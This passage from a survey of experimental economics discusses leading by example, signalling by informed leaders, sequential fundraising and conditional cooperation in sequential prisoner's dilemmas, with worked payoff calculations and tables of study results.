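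Without a leader, players put an average of 17.4 tokens into the harmful project, holding back 13 per cent of their endowment. Followers put in 13 per cent fewer tokens, about 15.1, and so held back nearly a quarter of their endowment. *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (2000), an earlier version of the study, reports a 15 per cent reduction and significantly higher total earnings with a leader.

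The example worked, then, but followers came nowhere near matching it. The leaders recovered only part of what it cost them. If they put in 3 tokens on average, the middle of the permitted range, the payoff rules give these earnings per round:

| | Tokens in the harmful project | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Player in a group without a leader | 17.4 | 4.5 |
| Leader | 3 | 2.5 |
| Follower | 15.1 | 6.2 |

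Each leader gave up 2.9 in direct returns and got back 0.9 through the followers' restraint. Followers held back about 0.16 tokens for each token the leader held back, while the break-even point in this game is again 0.5. About three-fifths of the group's extra earnings came from the leader's own holding back, and the rest came from the followers' response.

Persistence did not stop the usual decline in cooperation either. Van der Heijden and Moxnes estimated that harmful investment in this experiment rose by 0.44 tokens a round, close to the 0.40 they found when leaders chose freely. This counts against the slow build-up that the Erfurt estimates imply, though the comparison is rough because players in the harm game cooperated far less to begin with, so a leader had fewer people willing to follow.

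### Leaders free to choose in the same game

The companion study used the same payoffs with nine groups whose leaders decided for themselves. These leaders put 15.9 tokens into the harmful project and their followers put in 16.2, so the leaders hardly set an example. Followers reduced their investment by 0.28 tokens for each token the leader held back. At that rate, leaders would have lost money by setting an example, so those who cared only about their own earnings were right not to.

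In another set of rounds, van der Heijden and Moxnes changed the leader's payoffs so that restraint cost the leader nothing. If followers responded at all positively, the leader would then do best by putting nothing into the harmful project. Leaders still put 12.3 tokens into it. They seem to have tried to set a good example in the early rounds and then gradually returned to the project, perhaps to punish followers who had not responded. Like the leaders in Erfurt, they gave up, even though doing so saved them nothing.

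Followers also responded less to these leaders, with an estimated response of 0.15 tokens compared with 0.28, but the difference was not significant. They may have seen no need to make a sacrifice when contributing cost the leader nothing. *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* supports this explanation. It compared leaders with different costs and found that a given example had a stronger effect on followers when it cost the leader more.

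The companion study contains a second sign that a leader's first choice has a lasting effect on followers. Van der Heijden and Moxnes explained followers' choices better with a model that weighted the leader's first-round choice separately. When leaders and followers had the same costs, a leader who opened with 15 tokens in the harmful project instead of 20 lowered followers' later investment by an estimated 3.7 tokens. Going from 15 to 10 lowered it by another 1.9, and going from 5 to zero by only 0.1. On these figures, a moderate initial cut achieves most of the effect of cutting to zero. But Van der Heijden and Moxnes devised the model after seeing that the results of their two experiments did not agree, so it needs a test on new data.

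### When it pays to hold firm

Whether a leader should keep giving 20 tokens depends first on what the followers would give otherwise. In the table of the matching leader, followers give nothing if the leader gives nothing, so all of their 15.8 tokens are a response to the example. If they would have given 8 tokens anyway, the leader would earn more by giving nothing (29.6) than by giving everything (27.0). A leader who has never given less cannot tell which case applies, and giving less to find out risks damaging the expectations that the example has built up.

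If followers respond slowly, as the Erfurt estimates suggest, a leader should keep her contributions high in the early rounds and can expect no return on generosity in the last round or two. A leader who cares about the other members has a further reason to continue. Each token she contributes costs her 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total, so if she values their earnings half as much as her own, she breaks even without any response from them.

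Earning less than everyone else also annoys leaders, which is why Gächter and Renner remark that good leaders need to be thick-skinned. If followers always give 79 per cent of what the leader gives, each token the leader gives adds 0.35 tokens to the leader's earnings but puts the leader another 0.21 tokens behind each follower. Leading is therefore worthwhile unless the leader minds falling a token behind each follower more than 1.66 times as much as losing a token.

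That calculation gives the same result at every level of giving, so a leader should give all 20 tokens if they can accept giving more than the followers, and none otherwise. A leader who gives less step by step isn't following this calculation and may be copying the followers, as the followers had copied the leader.

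## A leader who knows what the project is worth

In the experiments described so far, everyone knew what a contribution would pay, so followers could learn nothing about the project by watching the leader. Outside the laboratory, a leader often knows more about the project than the people she wants to follow her. A manager may have seen the sales figures, and a major donor may have paid experts to look into a charity. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how such a leader can get rational people to follow her when she has reasons to mislead them.

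She has those reasons because she gains from their effort whether the project is excellent or mediocre. Praising the project requires no sacrifice, so she would call a mediocre one excellent, and followers who understand this will discount what she says. Her own effort is more convincing because it does require a sacrifice. If she works harder than would be worth her while on a mediocre project, followers can infer that this one is better. Economists call this signalling, which means conveying private knowledge through an action that would not be worth taking if that knowledge were different.

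### How hard the leader has to work

Hermalin (2014), in *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?*, gives a simple version of the model. A leader and *N* followers each decide how much effort to put in. Each receives θ times the group's total effort, minus *e*²/2, where *e* is their own effort. Only the leader knows θ, which measures how productive the project is. A follower who knew θ would choose an effort of θ, because any further effort would reduce his payoff.

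Suppose there are two followers and θ is 3. If they believed whatever the leader told them, she could say that θ was 4, and each would work 4 instead of 3. She would then receive an extra 3 × 2 = 6 without doing any more work herself.

Now suppose the followers ignore her words and watch her effort, which they assume to be twice θ. The table shows what she would earn from different levels of effort.

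| Leader's effort | θ that followers infer, and their own effort | Leader earns if θ is 3 | Leader earns if θ is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 24 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 30 |

The leader does best by working 6 if θ is 3 and 8 if θ is 4, so the followers' assumption is correct. If θ is 3, she could work 8 to make them think it was 4, but she would be 2 worse off. A leader with a better project is willing to work harder to convince her followers because each unit of their effort earns her more.

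With more followers, a leader has more to gain by exaggerating, so she must work harder still to be convincing. If θ could be as low as zero, her effort is

θ × (1 + √(1 + 4*N*)) / 2,

which is 2θ with two followers, 3θ with six and 5θ with twenty.

This leaves the leader worse off. If all three people had known that θ was 3, each would have worked 3 and earned 22.5. When only the leader knows, she earns 18 and each follower earns 31.5, even though the followers respond exactly as she hoped. But together the three earn 81 instead of 67.5. People who know θ work less than would be best for the group because they ignore what their effort is worth to the others. The leader's extra effort makes up part of the shortfall.

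### Sacrificing money

Hermalin's second device is a visible sacrifice, in which the leader gives up part of her payoff. In the example, suppose the two followers cannot see her effort but can see her throw money away, and expect her to throw away θ². A leader with θ of 3 then throws away 9 and earns 13.5. Throwing away 16, as if θ were 4, would leave her with 12.5, so she has no reason to exaggerate. She still earns less than the 18 she would get by working visibly, because the money she throws away produces nothing.

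Paying the 9 to the followers would avoid the waste and cost the leader just as much, so in theory it should convince them just as well. Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership in Teams*, tested both kinds of sacrifice in an experiment. Giving up money worked as a truthful signal when the money was lost, but not when the follower received it. An earlier version, *Leadership by Signaling in Teams*, also found that leaders did not use payments to the follower as a truthful signal.

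One possible reason is that a payment is also a gift. A leader with a poor project also has a reason to pay, because she may hope that the follower will repay the gift with effort. The follower can then no longer use the payment to tell good projects from poor ones.

### Announcing the first gift to a charity

Fundraisers often open a campaign by announcing a large gift. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, points out that standard theory gives them no reason to do this. When donors already know what a charity is worth, each gives less if others have given more. A donor who moves first and can commit to giving only once will therefore give little and leave the rest to others, so announcing her gift lowers the total. If she can give again later, the announcement doesn't change the total.

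Vesterlund's explanation is that a large gift is evidence of the charity's quality. Her model has two donors with equal incomes and a charity that is equally likely to be valuable or useless. The first donor can pay to find out which it is. Suppose each donor has an income of 100. If both knew that the charity was valuable, each would give 33, for a total of 67. If neither investigated, each would give 11, and the charity would collect 22 whether it was valuable or useless.

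Now suppose that the first donor investigates, learns that the charity is valuable, and makes a gift that the fundraiser announces. The second donor cannot see whether she investigated. A donor who had not investigated would also like others to give more, and might make a generous gift to look well informed. To rule this out, the informed donor must give more than an uninformed donor would be willing to give. If both kinds of charity always announce the first gift, she must give about 43. The second donor then gives about 28, so the valuable charity collects just over 70, more than it would have received if both donors had known its quality from the start, while a useless charity receives nothing.

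In this case, the first donor will investigate only if investigating costs her less than about 19 per cent of her income. If it costs less than 5 per cent, the model also has an equilibrium in which valuable charities do not announce gifts. In that equilibrium, the first donor investigates, the second gives nothing, and a valuable charity collects less than 50. Vesterlund considers announcements more likely because valuable charities do better with them. Her argument also depends on charities reporting the first gift truthfully.

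She cites a study of an American telethon, in which viewers gave an average of $771 an hour when local presenters read out pledges and $412 when they did not. In a third format, with national presenters and no pledges read out, the average was $312. She treats the figures with caution because the organisers planned to alternate between the three formats every 15 minutes but often didn't. The result also doesn't show why viewers gave more. They may have taken other people's pledges as evidence that the cause was good, or wanted to hear their own names on television.

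### An experiment with three possible returns

Reciprocity could also explain why people give after seeing a large gift. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, separated the two explanations by varying what followers knew. A leader and a follower each chose between keeping 40 pence and contributing it. Each contribution paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence with equal probability, so the MPCR was 0, 0.75 or 1.5. The leader always knew the MPCR.

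The players face the usual public goods problem only at 30 pence. In that case, a player who contributes gives up 40 pence and gets 30 back, but the pair gains 20. At 60 pence, even a selfish player should contribute, and at zero nobody should.

Suppose first that the follower doesn't know the return and cannot see the leader's choice. He expects a contribution to return 30 pence on average, so he keeps his 40 pence. The leader cannot influence him and contributes only when the return is 60 pence.

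If the follower can see the leader's choice, he can learn about the return from it. Suppose he always copies her. If the return is zero, she would lose 40 pence by contributing. If it is 30 pence, she earns 60 when they both contribute, compared with 40 when neither does. If it is 60 pence, she earns 120 when they both contribute. She therefore contributes when the return is 30 or 60 pence but not when it is zero. When the follower sees her contribute, he can work out that the return is either 30 or 60, an average of 45, so he gains 5 pence on average by copying her. When he sees her keep her money, he knows that a contribution would be worthless.

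This is the only equilibrium. If the follower refused to copy a contribution, the leader would contribute only at 60 pence, so he would want to copy her. Once he did, she would want to contribute at 30 pence as well.

A follower who knows that the return is 30 pence has no selfish reason to copy the leader, so he keeps his money. The leader expects this and keeps hers, and each ends up with 40 pence instead of 60. Both players are therefore better off if the follower doesn't know that the return is 30 pence.

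| Return on a contribution | Follower knows the return | Follower doesn't know and cannot see the leader's choice | Follower doesn't know but sees the leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pence | Neither contributes | Neither contributes | Neither contributes |
| 30 pence | Neither contributes | Neither contributes | Both contribute |
| 60 pence | Both contribute | Only the leader contributes | Both contribute |

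These predictions assume selfish players. Suppose the return is 30 pence and the leader has contributed. A follower who keeps his money earns 70 pence while she earns 30. If being 40 pence ahead of her bothers him more than losing 10 pence would, he will copy her, and a leader who expects this will contribute. A sense of fairness could therefore produce the same result as signalling, but it should do so even when the follower knows the return. *After you* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2005), in which some groups chose their own order of moves, could not test this because none of its followers knew the return.

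The 2007 experiment assigned 192 students in Nottingham to four conditions, which varied whether followers knew the return and whether they saw the leader's choice. Each condition had four sessions of 12 students, who kept the same role for 18 rounds and changed partners after each round. The leader chose first in every condition, so the comparison separates the effect of seeing her choice from any effect of timing.

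### What the followers copied

| | Uninformed follower, leader's choice hidden | Uninformed follower, leader's choice visible | Informed follower, leader's choice hidden | Informed follower, leader's choice visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders contributing at 30 pence | 15% | 75% | 16% | 27% |
| Followers contributing at 30 pence | 29% | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Leaders contributing at all returns | 38% | 58% | 38% | 40% |
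| Followers contributing at all returns | 34% | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| Contributions per session, out of 216 | 77 | 117 | 87 | 81 |

When followers did not know the return, making the leader's choice visible raised total contributions by about 50 per cent. Each of the four sessions with a visible choice had a higher total than any of the four with a hidden choice. Followers copied 81 per cent of the leader's contributions and 92 per cent of her refusals.

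When the return is 30 pence, contributing costs the leader 10 pence net and earns her another 30 if it persuades the follower to contribute. She therefore gains on average if it raises the chance that he contributes by more than about 33 percentage points. In the experiment it raised that chance by 73 points. Most leaders with this return seem to have expected a large enough effect from the start, since 75 per cent of them contributed in the first round.

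When followers could see the leader's choice, average earnings over a session rose from £10.10 to £11.70 for leaders and from £10.40 to £12.30 for followers. Leaders still earned less than followers, as they did in Erfurt, but here they gained from having their choice seen.

The results were very different when followers knew the return. When it was 30 pence, they contributed a third of the time if the leader had contributed, and never if she had not. This is clear evidence of reciprocity, and the rate is close to the 37 per cent that Clark and Sefton found in a similar two-player game. But with followers copying a third of the time, leaders who contributed only broke even on average, and just 27 per cent of leaders contributed.

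Followers at 30 pence also contributed less when they could see the leader's choice. They usually saw that she had not contributed and then kept their own money, whereas followers who could not see her choice may have hoped that she had contributed. Total contributions were slightly lower when the choice was visible, but the difference was not significant.

In theory, pairs with a visible leader should have earned more if the follower was uninformed. Contributions were much higher with uninformed followers, at 117 per session compared with 81, but Potters and colleagues found no significant difference in earnings. Uninformed followers contributed more often than informed ones to the moderately good projects, at 30 pence, which added 20 pence to the pair's earnings each time. But they sometimes failed to contribute to the best projects, at 60 pence, which cost the pair 80 pence each time.

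### Signalling or reciprocity?

Meidinger and Villeval, by contrast, found that reciprocity explained an informed leader's influence better than signalling did. In their experiment, as in Hermalin's model, the follower could see how much effort the leader made.

Potters and colleagues suggest that the games explain the difference. Theirs has a single equilibrium when the follower is uninformed and can see the leader's choice. That equilibrium is also the best outcome for the pair and pays both players equally, so players can settle on it easily. Meidinger and Villeval used a more complicated game with several equilibria, none of which was efficient or gave the leader and follower equal payoffs. Their players also met repeatedly, which gave reciprocity more chance to develop, while the Nottingham students changed partners every round.

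Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, and Potters and colleagues call for experiments that vary them systematically. Reciprocity may also have led some followers in Nottingham to copy the leader. An uninformed follower stood to gain only about 5 pence by copying a contribution, so even a slight wish to treat the leader fairly could have determined his choice. Still, followers copied far more often when they did not know the return, so reciprocity alone cannot explain the result.

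A study of team production by Abe, Kobayashi and Suehiro (2010) also supports signalling. Players who expected the team to be more productive tended to lead, and those who expected it to be less productive tended to follow. This pattern did not appear when the researchers removed the uncertainty or when they changed the payoffs to include a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating. A leader's private information may therefore be of little use if her followers still expect to gain by free riding.

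Cartwright, Chai and Xue (2025) consider another kind of private information, a player's knowledge of their own social value orientation (how much weight they give to other people's payoffs). They argue that this knowledge should affect contributions in a game with a leader if people follow a norm they have internalised, but not if they respond to their beliefs about what others will give and expect.

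### Keeping followers uninformed

The Nottingham leaders could influence followers when the return was 30 pence because followers who saw a contribution could rule out a return of zero but couldn't tell 30 pence from 60. Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin (2007), in *Leadership and Information*, show in theory that when a leader's action reveals only part of what the leader knows, a group can reach the best possible outcome even though every member has a reason to free ride. The leader in their model needs information that the others lack, but no special talent.

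Followers must still expect to gain by following. In Nottingham, 30 and 60 pence were equally likely, so a contribution by the leader implied an average return of 45 pence. If a return of 30 pence had been more than twice as likely as one of 60, the average would have been below 40, and a selfish follower would have lost money by copying every contribution. Komai and Stegeman (2010), in *Leadership based on asymmetric information*, find that followers ignore a leader who fails a credibility condition, and that the results are then very inefficient.

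Komai and Stegeman also find that a leader's credibility is more likely to fail in a large organisation, possibly because having many followers gives her a reason to back very poor projects. If nine followers copied everything she did, she would gain by contributing at any return above 4 pence, so her contribution would be weak evidence that a project was worth 40 pence to anyone else.

One remedy they propose is to appoint a leader for whom leading is costly. If contributing had cost the Nottingham leaders 70 pence instead of 40, they would have gained from it only at 60 pence. Followers could then have copied them without hesitation, although the pair would have missed the gains at 30 pence. Another remedy is to appoint several leaders.

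Kyriazis and Lou (2023), in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, model how a leader coordinates followers. She achieves the efficient outcome if the followers' own information is sufficiently imprecise. If they are well informed, she may fail to coordinate them, or may even choose an inefficient action herself.

Groups of three also follow an informed leader. In Komai and Grossman (2008), *Leadership and Gender*, a leader and two followers each had $10 to invest. In the best of three equally likely scenarios, each earned $20 if all invested. In the middle scenario, each earned $13 if all invested, but a member who held back while the other two invested earned $15. In the worst, investors lost everything. Only the leader knew which scenario applied, and the followers saw whether she had invested before they decided.

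Leaders invested in 119 of their 127 decisions in the best scenario and in only 1 of 133 in the worst. The middle scenario was riskier for them, because a leader who invested would lose $1 if one follower refused and $5 if both did. When followers knew nothing about the leader except her choice, seeing her invest raised a follower's estimated probability of investing by about 74 percentage points, almost the same effect as in Nottingham.

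Each follower also had to consider what the other would do. Suppose leaders always invest in the best and middle scenarios. If the other follower copies the leader's investment, a follower earns $16.50 on average by copying it too and $16 by holding back. If the other follower holds back, copying earns only $11 and holding back earns $13. Copying therefore pays only if a follower is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will copy too. But Komai and Grossman had no condition with informed followers, so their results cannot show whether withholding the information helped.

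Komai, Grossman and Deters (2011) studied the role of information in a later experiment, *Leadership and information in a single-shot collective action game*. According to *Leadership and the effective choice of information regime* (2017), economic research suggests that limiting what leaders can tell followers can sometimes overcome both free riding and failures to coordinate. Followers then lack the information they would need to defect profitably. The 2017 study tested whether leaders choose to withhold information when doing so would help the group.

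Keeping the return secret may be harder for a leader who could reveal it than for one who couldn't. Suppose a leader in Nottingham could have shown the follower proof of the return. If it was 60 pence, she would have wanted to, because a follower who knew this would almost certainly contribute. Followers would then have suspected that a leader who contributed without offering proof had a return of only 30 pence, and they would have kept their money. The leader's example works at 30 pence only if followers believe that she would also have stayed silent at 60.

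## Replies to a first mover in the sequential prisoner's dilemma

Pairs in Nottingham played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which a leader cooperates or defects and a follower responds after seeing that choice. When followers knew that a contribution returned 30 pence to each player, they copied the leader's contribution only a third of the time.

| | Second mover cooperates | Second mover defects |
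|---|---|---|
| First mover cooperates | Both earn R | First mover earns S, second mover earns T |
| First mover defects | First mover earns T, second mover earns S | Both earn P |

T is the temptation payoff, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and S the loser's payoff, which goes to a player who cooperates alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. In Nottingham, the payoffs were 70, 60, 40 and 30 pence.

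Selfish players both defect because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. The backward induction is the same as in the public goods game.

Unlike followers in the larger games, the second mover here doesn't have to guess what other followers will do, a guess that mattered a great deal in Erfurt, and he cannot give slightly less than the leader. Experimenters can also change what he gains by defecting without changing what the first mover loses. In the public goods game, a higher MPCR changes both, because it makes keeping a token less profitable for the follower and more costly for everyone else.

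In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Clark and Sefton (2001) ran the game in Britain and the United States. Participants played it ten times, with a new partner each time, and learned the result after each game. Some second movers cooperated after the first mover cooperated, but they hardly ever did so after she defected. The first mover's choice influenced them more than anything else the experiment examined. Clark and Sefton take this as evidence of reciprocity rather than unconditional altruism, since an altruist would also have helped some of the first movers who defected.

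Cooperation declined as people played more games, and second movers returned it less often when T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, was twice as large. But doubling T also meant that the pair earned more in total when only the second mover defected than when both cooperated. In the Nottingham game, for example, doubling T would give the pair 170 pence if only the second mover defected and 120 if both cooperated. Some second movers may therefore have defected to increase the pair's total earnings.

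### The same person in eight games

Clark and Sefton gave different people different payoffs, so they could not see whether the same person would reply differently when the payoffs changed. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) had everyone play eight games with different payoffs. They recruited 138 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 106 finished. In each game, participants made a choice as first mover and stated how they would reply to cooperation and to defection as second mover. At the end, a random draw selected one game for payment and assigned the roles. Participants learned nothing about their partner's choices before then, so a change of reply between games could not be a reaction to the partner.

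R was 500 tokens in every game, and mutual cooperation always gave the pair the highest total. The games varied the second mover's gain from defecting, (T − R)/R, and the first mover's resulting loss, (R − S)/R. The gain was 20 per cent when T was 600 and 60 per cent when T was 800. The loss ranged from 64 per cent, when S was 180, to 96 per cent, when S was 20. A second mover who weighs their own earnings against the first mover's should respond to both figures, while one who returns cooperation on principle should ignore them.

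Only 13 per cent of the participants replied in kind in all eight games, cooperating when the first mover cooperated and defecting when the first mover defected. Another 13 per cent always free rode. The other 74 per cent changed strategy at least once, and on average they replied in kind in three games and free rode in three. Calling someone a conditional cooperator based on one game can therefore be misleading.

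### How much a second mover must dislike being ahead

Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion predicts which games should change a person's reply. Suppose the first mover has cooperated. If the second mover cooperates as well, both earn R. If he defects he earns T, but he ends up T − S ahead of her. Let β stand for how much he minds each token of that lead. Defecting is then worth T − β(T − S) to him, and he cooperates if R is more than that, which means

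β > (T − R) / (T − S).

In game 6, T is 600 and S is 40, so the threshold is 100/560, or about 0.18. The second mover returns cooperation if being a token ahead bothers him at least 18 per cent as much as losing a token. In game 7, T is 800 and S is 180, so the threshold rises to 300/620, or about 0.48.

The same person will defect if the first mover has defected, because cooperating would lower his earnings from P to S and leave him far behind her. So even if he cares only about how the earnings are divided, he behaves like someone who repays kindness with kindness. The replies Clark and Sefton observed fit this explanation as well as they fit reciprocity.

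The table lists the eight games by threshold. The last two columns show how often second movers replied in kind in the online experiment and in a repeat with students. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) reports the repeat, which 143 students completed at the University of Nottingham.

| Game | T | S | P | Threshold for β | Online participants | Students |
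|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 20 | 200 | 0.17 | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| 6 | 600 | 40 | 400 | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 600 | 90 | 200 | 0.20 | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| 5 | 600 | 180 | 400 | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 800 | 20 | 200 | 0.38 | 38.7% | 32.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 40 | 400 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 800 | 90 | 200 | 0.42 | 33.0% | 28.0% |
| 7 | 800 | 180 | 400 | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

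In both groups, about 42 per cent replied in kind in the four games with the lowest thresholds and about 33 per cent in the other four. Within each set of four, the share followed the threshold less regularly. Most of the differences between pairs of games online were not significant on their own, but in a regression using all eight games, both gain and damage mattered. Raising the gain by 10 percentage points lowered the share who replied in kind by an estimated 2.5 points, and raising the damage by the same amount increased that share by an estimated 2.7 points.

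The students were a little more selfish, with 19 per cent always free riding and 10 per cent always replying in kind, but most also changed strategy between games. These results are harder to reconcile with Thöni and Volk's finding that the proportion of conditional cooperators was similar across 17 public goods experiments with different payoffs. However, the proportion can stay the same even when individuals change strategy, and those experiments had different participants.

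The online participants also replied in kind less often in later games, by about 2 percentage points a game, even though they received no feedback. Some of the decline Clark and Sefton found may therefore not have been a response to uncooperative partners either. The students showed no significant decline.

### Concern for the first mover, or mistakes?

Baader and colleagues point out that selfish people who make errors could produce the same pattern. They would cooperate by mistake more often when defecting gained them little. Even damage could affect their choices, because first movers are less likely to cooperate when it is large. A second mover's reply to cooperation is then less likely to count, so he has less reason to choose it carefully.

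To separate the two explanations, Baader and colleagues had 194 students, half as first movers and half as second movers, play 64 games in the laboratory. Second movers chose only how to respond to cooperation. Because few people cooperate after a defection, the program defected for them whenever the first mover defected. In 16 of the games, T was 400 and R was 500, so defecting on a cooperator would have earned the second mover 100 points less than cooperating. Second movers cooperated in 97 per cent of these cases. When T was 1,000 and defecting earned them 500 points more, they cooperated 20 per cent of the time.

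Because each person made so many decisions, Baader and colleagues could estimate how erratically each second mover chose and how much weight each gave to the first mover's earnings. They obtained usable estimates for 70 of the 97 second movers. The weight, which plays the same role as β in the formula above, averaged 0.41, leaving 0.59 for the second mover's own earnings. It was significantly above zero for 64 of the 70. A second mover with a weight of exactly 0.41 who made no errors would return cooperation in six of the eight earlier games and defect in games 3 and 7.

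A model of selfish players who make errors correctly predicted 80 per cent of these people's choices, and adding concern for the first mover raised this to 89 per cent. The 80 per cent is high partly because many choices were easy to predict. Simply predicting that each person would always make their more common choice was correct 67 per cent of the time.

Baader and colleagues also tested whether second movers wanted to repay kindness. If they did, they should have cared how much the first mover gave up or risked by cooperating, which depends on P. The weight second movers gave to her earnings varied significantly with P for only 4 of the 68 people tested, at a 10 per cent significance level that would produce about 7 such cases by chance. This is fairly strong evidence that people returned cooperation because of what defecting would do to the first mover's earnings, and not as a reward.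 The experiment did not test retaliation, because second movers could not choose how to answer a defection.

In the published version, Baader and colleagues (2024) conclude that conditional cooperation results from a person's concern for others combined with the incentives of the game, and is not a fixed trait. They see no conflict with experiments in which people who returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also tended to do so in a public goods game, because a person who cares enough about others may cooperate in both.

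### When the same two players may meet again

Unlike the second movers discussed so far, one who may meet the same first mover again has a selfish reason to return cooperation. Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, studied this with 540 participants in Valencia. After each round, a pair played another with a known probability δ of 0.5 or 0.75, so the game lasted two or four rounds on average. Players never knew which round would be their last, so cooperation could not unravel backward from a known final round.

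Two players who both cooperated each earned 32, 40 or 48 (R), and two who both defected each earned 25 (P). If only one defected, the defector earned 50 (T) and the cooperator 12 (S). In some sessions the two players moved at the same time, and in others one moved first. Everyone played 50 repeated games and was randomly re-paired for each one. In the sequential sessions, a draw also decided who moved first.

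The condition under which two selfish players can sustain cooperation does not depend on the order of moves. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in every round. One who defects earns T once and P from then on. Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs, cooperation is possible between selfish players only if δ is at least 0.72 when R is 32, 0.40 when R is 40 and 0.08 when R is 48. Every version met this condition except the one with R at 32 and δ at 0.5.

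That condition assumes that each player trusts the other to cooperate. Take R at 40 and δ at 0.5, which means one more round on average after the first. If both players move at the same time, a player's expected earnings are:

- 80 if both cooperate, compared with 50 + 25 = 75 for defecting against a partner who starts by cooperating.
- 12 + 25 = 37 for starting to cooperate with a partner who always defects, compared with 50 for always defecting too.

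Cooperating gains a player 5 if the partner is willing to cooperate and loses 13 if not. It is therefore worth trying only if the player thinks there is at least a 13/18, or 72 per cent, chance that the partner is willing.

The second mover sees the first mover's choice before he makes his own. If she cooperates, he can cooperate too and expect 80 instead of 75. If she defects, he can defect as well and expect 50, so he never has to risk getting 37 by cooperating with a defector.

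The first mover also has much more reason to cooperate than a player in the simultaneous game. Ghidoni and Suetens assume that she knows the second mover's reasoning and so has no doubt about his reply. Even if she is unsure, she can no longer take advantage of a willing partner, because he will see her defect and defect too, leaving her with 50 instead of 75. Cooperating gains her 30 if he cooperates in return and loses her 13 if he does not, so she needs to be only about 30 per cent sure that he will.

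The table repeats this calculation for all six versions and shows how moving in turn affected cooperation. Ghidoni and Suetens measured this effect in the first rounds of the last 20 games, when players had plenty of experience.

| R | δ | How sure a player must be if both move at once | How sure a first mover must be | Effect of moving in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | Cooperating never pays | 48% | Small: cooperation near zero in either order |
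| 32 | 0.75 | 81% | 32% | Up by about 40 points |
| 40 | 0.5 | 72% | 30% | Up by about 40 points |
| 48 | 0.5 | 38% | 22% | Up by about 40 points |
| 40 | 0.75 | 27% | 18% | Slightly higher, not significant |
| 48 | 0.75 | 16% | 12% | Small: cooperation near 100% in either order |

In the three versions with large increases, both first and second movers cooperated more than players in the simultaneous game. When R was 48 and the game was likely to continue, players cooperated even when they moved simultaneously.

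Second movers returned between 44 and 95 per cent of first movers' cooperation, depending on the payoffs. They need not have been especially kind, since returning it was usually in their own interest. A selfish second mover would defect only in the version with R at 32 and δ at 0.5. Of the 54 second movers in that version who ever faced a first mover who cooperated, 18 returned the cooperation more than half the time. When they moved first themselves, most of these 18 cooperated less often than would have been most profitable given the replies in their group.

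Moving in turn may still increase cooperation a little when selfish players could not sustain it. Ghidoni and Suetens cite an experiment by Kartal and Müller under these conditions, in which moving in turn raised cooperation by about 20 percentage points. They report that in single-round games the effect varies with the payoffs and the participants.

The second mover's protection also depends on there being only one second mover. In a group with a leader and three followers, each follower sees what the leader has done but not what the other two followers will do, so he can still cooperate while they defect. This may be one reason leaders in Erfurt achieved so little in a repeated game. A player who doesn't know whether others will move after him lacks the same protection. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner’s Dilemma Game* (2025) examines this situation in groups of five.

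### Payoffs that favour a first cooperative move

A second mover is most likely to return cooperation if he gains little by defecting, if defecting would do the first mover a lot of damage, and if he expects to meet her again. But the payoffs that make him most likely to return it are not always those that make it worth her while to offer it. In a single round, if he always answers defection with defection, she gains on average by cooperating when the chance that he will return it is above

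(P − S) / (R − S).

In game 6, where second movers replied in kind most often, a first mover needs a 78 per cent chance that her cooperation will be returned for cooperating to pay. Among the online participants, 48 per cent replied in kind and about 12 per cent cooperated whatever she did, so about 60 per cent returned cooperation. In game 1, 36 per cent replied in kind, but she needs only a 27 per cent chance. The main difference is P, which was 400 in game 6 and 200 in game 1. P had no significant effect on the replies, but it is what a first mover gives up by cooperating. Some second movers also cooperated after a defection, which makes defecting more attractive than the formula implies. On the average figures, cooperating would still have earned her slightly more than defecting in game 1, but much less in game 6.

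Protecting the first mover from loss also makes second movers more willing to defect, because defecting harms her less. When the payoff from mutual defection (P) was 200, raising the payoff to a lone cooperator (S) from 20 to 90 lowered the share of second movers who returned cooperation by 5 to 7 percentage points. But the chance of a cooperative reply that made cooperating worthwhile for the first mover also fell, from 38 to 27 per cent, so on balance the protection helped her.

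Reducing T has no such drawback. First movers in the 64-game experiment seem to have understood how much T matters. When T was 1,000, they expected second movers to return cooperation 24 per cent of the time, close to the actual 20 per cent, and when T was 400, they expected 85 per cent. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gaechter, Lee and Sefton, 2020) reports that in a prisoner's dilemma played once, a higher temptation payoff likewise made people less willing to cooperate and led them to expect less cooperation from their partner. A lower T also makes cooperation easier to sustain when players may meet again. In Valencia, with R at 32, cutting T from 50 to 40 would have reduced the probability of another round needed to sustain cooperation from 0.72 to 0.53.

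## Sequential giving when players are self-interested

In the ordinary public goods game, each token contributed returns the same amount however many are already in the pot. In many real projects, each additional contribution adds less than the one before. A harbour's first lifeboat, for example, is worth far more than its fifth. A leader's contribution to such a project reduces what followers gain by adding their own, so a selfish leader can give little and leave the others to pay, as in the standard theory of fundraising.

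Varian showed in 1994 that when players know one another's preferences and care only about their own earnings, contributing in turn rather than simultaneously can lower total contributions but never raises them. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues turned his model into a two-player experiment in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (2009).

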